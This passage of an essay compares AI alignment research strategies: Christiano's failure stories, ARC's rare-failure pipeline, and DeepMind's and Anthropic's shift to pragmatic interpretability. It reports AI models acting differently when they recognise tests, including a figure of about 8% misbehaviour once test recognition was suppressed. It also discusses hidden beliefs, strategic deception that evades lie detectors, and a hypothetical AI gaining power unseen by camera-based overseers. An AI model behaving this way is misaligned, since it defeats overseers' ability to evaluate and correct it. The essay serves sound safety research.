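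His first example is an AI that sees the world through cameras and predicts what they would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan that people would rate highest. In the failure story, the AI finds a plan that looks wonderful on camera but gives it power in a way that viewers can't see. The next algorithm therefore has to help people learn what the AI knows beyond what the cameras show.

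Christiano takes his next research problem from whatever broke his last idea, so he doesn't need a success story to find it. He also doesn't need to forecast what AI will look like or how quickly it will advance, because he wants an algorithm that survives a very wide range of failure stories. This lets him spend much of his time on simple or extreme cases that are easier to think about. He put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, and thought a failed search would probably still turn up some "hard cases", simple situations in which disaster seems unavoidable.

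One reader doubted that the method would be as useful to anyone else. The reader pointed out that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns, so it seemed possible to reject every idea on that ground. The reply was that a story has to describe how something bad happens, so a general worry doesn't count. That rule is sensible, but people with different imaginations will still reject different algorithms.

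The standard is also very high. If an algorithm worked in 98% of plausible futures, Christiano would keep looking for a better one, because he could describe the 2% where it fails. But a company that has to release a system next month and has nothing better should probably use the algorithm. A funder who supported only work like Christiano's would also be funding nobody to persuade companies to adopt the algorithm once it existed.

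An ARC researcher has since described the pipeline they hope will align a powerful AI. People would detect structure as it forms in a model during training, use that structure to estimate the probability that the model fails catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate. This could matter a great deal for rare failures. If a model does something terrible once in a billion uses, a million tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. ARC wants to be able to estimate the probability of such a failure without anyone having seen it happen.

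The pipeline runs from the first stage of training to a safer model, so it is a fairly complete story about one technical problem. A group can apparently start without such a story and write one after years of work, when it knows more about the steps.

### Why Google DeepMind gave up on full understanding

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by studying the activity inside it. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely, on the reasonable theory that people could check a system properly if they understood all of it. On December 1, 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from this goal.

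The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behavior that now mattered, such as agents reasoning at length in complicated environments. Newer models also did more things worth studying. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and especially valued work that would help if very powerful AI arrived in two to five years.

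Each project now needs a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help the arrival of powerful AI go well, and a proxy task, which the team can measure today to see whether it is getting closer. The main example is work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but only because it had become much better at recognizing tests. Lindsey's team found a pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The North Star was to stop models from acting differently when tested, and the proxy task was to do this in one current model.

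The DeepMind team had learned the value of proxy tasks from its own mistakes. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into simpler pieces in the hope that people can understand each one. The team judged progress largely by how accurately the pieces reproduced the original activity. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how high it needed to be or what an improvement meant for safety.

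Then the researchers tried a task with a clearer answer. They had predicted that detectors built from these pieces would work better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. The tool was still good at discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided it didn't deserve so much of the field's effort.

The team's original plan was incomplete in a way that a safety case would probably have shown, so this was not simply a victory over long-range planning. Anyone filling in the safety case would have had to state what accuracy the argument needed, and would have left that box blank. The team had no link between its measurements and its goal until the proxy tasks supplied one. The new process also keeps a little backcasting, since a focused project starts from an account of how the work could help. That is strength (c) of the completeness requirement, one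 story per project.

Exploratory projects can start from curiosity, but the team limits their time, ideally to two weeks, and then looks for a proxy task to confirm the findings. If the team can't find one, it moves on.

### Objections to measurable tasks

People who optimize a measure too hard often improve the score without achieving the goal behind it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, calls this the main risk of the new approach. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly think "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team's remedy is to keep asking how the task could differ from the goal, and to change the task when it does.

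One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raises a more basic objection. The commenter doubts that Newton or Darwin could have explained in advance how their discoveries would change the world, and expects that people will miss the most important breakthroughs if they must always explain how their work will help. Lehman and Stanley make a similar argument about ambitious objectives. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third points out that curiosity also led people to build powerful AI, so it isn't an obviously safe guide.

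Newton and Darwin are also a selective sample, because many other curious people spent their lives on questions that led nowhere, and a funder can't tell in advance who will succeed. The objection does justify funding some work that has no proxy task, and the DeepMind team doesn't rule that out. The team describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and says only that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on other work.

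### Anthropic's turn a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team had a similar long-term goal and made a similar decision. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but most of the stated reasons for the change concern new needs. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people learn less from reading what they write. AI systems have also been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people, and investigators want to know what a system was "thinking" when it acted. The company also wants to anticipate how its training will shape later models.

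People could notice all of these needs without a success story. Somebody at Anthropic had to explain an incident, and the interpretability team had relevant skills. A team that plans this way is very unlikely to overlook today's problems, but it could overlook one that takes five years to solve and hasn't caused an incident yet. Lindsey's team reduces this risk by continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize.

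The newer work has produced tools quickly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information. Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

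However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers had to check their findings with other methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that people can't trace which part of the activity led to a description and that the tool can describe thoughts the model never had. Lindsey agrees that such tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

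The two teams' decisions are not independent evidence against ambitious long-term plans. The DeepMind team used Lindsey's earlier work as its main example, and the two groups read each other's papers. Both teams also work for companies that release new models every few months and need help with them.

### What each approach produced and missed

The interpretability teams have achieved the most, because companies have used their methods on real models before release. UK AISI has mapped out open problems that other researchers can work on separately, but nobody has yet used debate to justify trusting a superhuman agent. Christiano's method led to hard cases and theory. The comparison favors the interpretability teams, though, because they set out to help with current models, while the other two groups were preparing for systems that didn't exist.

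Researchers in these programmes found errors at different speeds and in different ways. Christiano can discard an idea in an afternoon if he thinks of a good failure story, but he may never discover a flaw he can't imagine. Writing a safety case immediately shows where evidence is missing, but not whether the existing evidence is wrong. Researchers proposed the debate method in 2018, and by 2020 experiments with human debaters had exposed one of its most serious flaws, obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues were still relying on an unpublished solution to this problem in 2025.

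Proxy tasks are good at this, but the DeepMind team took a long time to start using them. The team says it learned little about how promising sparse autoencoders were in the first six months of the field's enthusiasm for them. A commenter on the team's post, who had left interpretability off a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems, considered the outcome entirely foreseeable. That judgment may be hindsight, but it suggests that an outside skeptic could have been as useful as a better metric.

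A safety case is likely to miss alternatives to the method it covers, which can lead a funder to put priorities in the wrong order. Christiano's failure stories are about algorithms, so they will rarely reveal that a government has to agree to something. Proxy tasks can miss problems that today's models don't have. Where the available tasks are very limited, the DeepMind team usually prefers to wait for more capable models. This is efficient if a problem first appears in a mild form, but otherwise nobody will have started working on it when it arrives.

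No one has compared these approaches under controlled conditions. The groups had different people, budgets and problems, and worked at different times. Nearly everything known about how well their methods worked comes from the people who chose them. A fair experiment would be hard to design. Researchers could hide a flaw in an AI model and see which of three similar teams finds it first, but that is a proxy task, so the team trained to work on proxy tasks would have an advantage. A fair test would have to let each team work for several years on problems it chose, then ask outsiders which results mattered.
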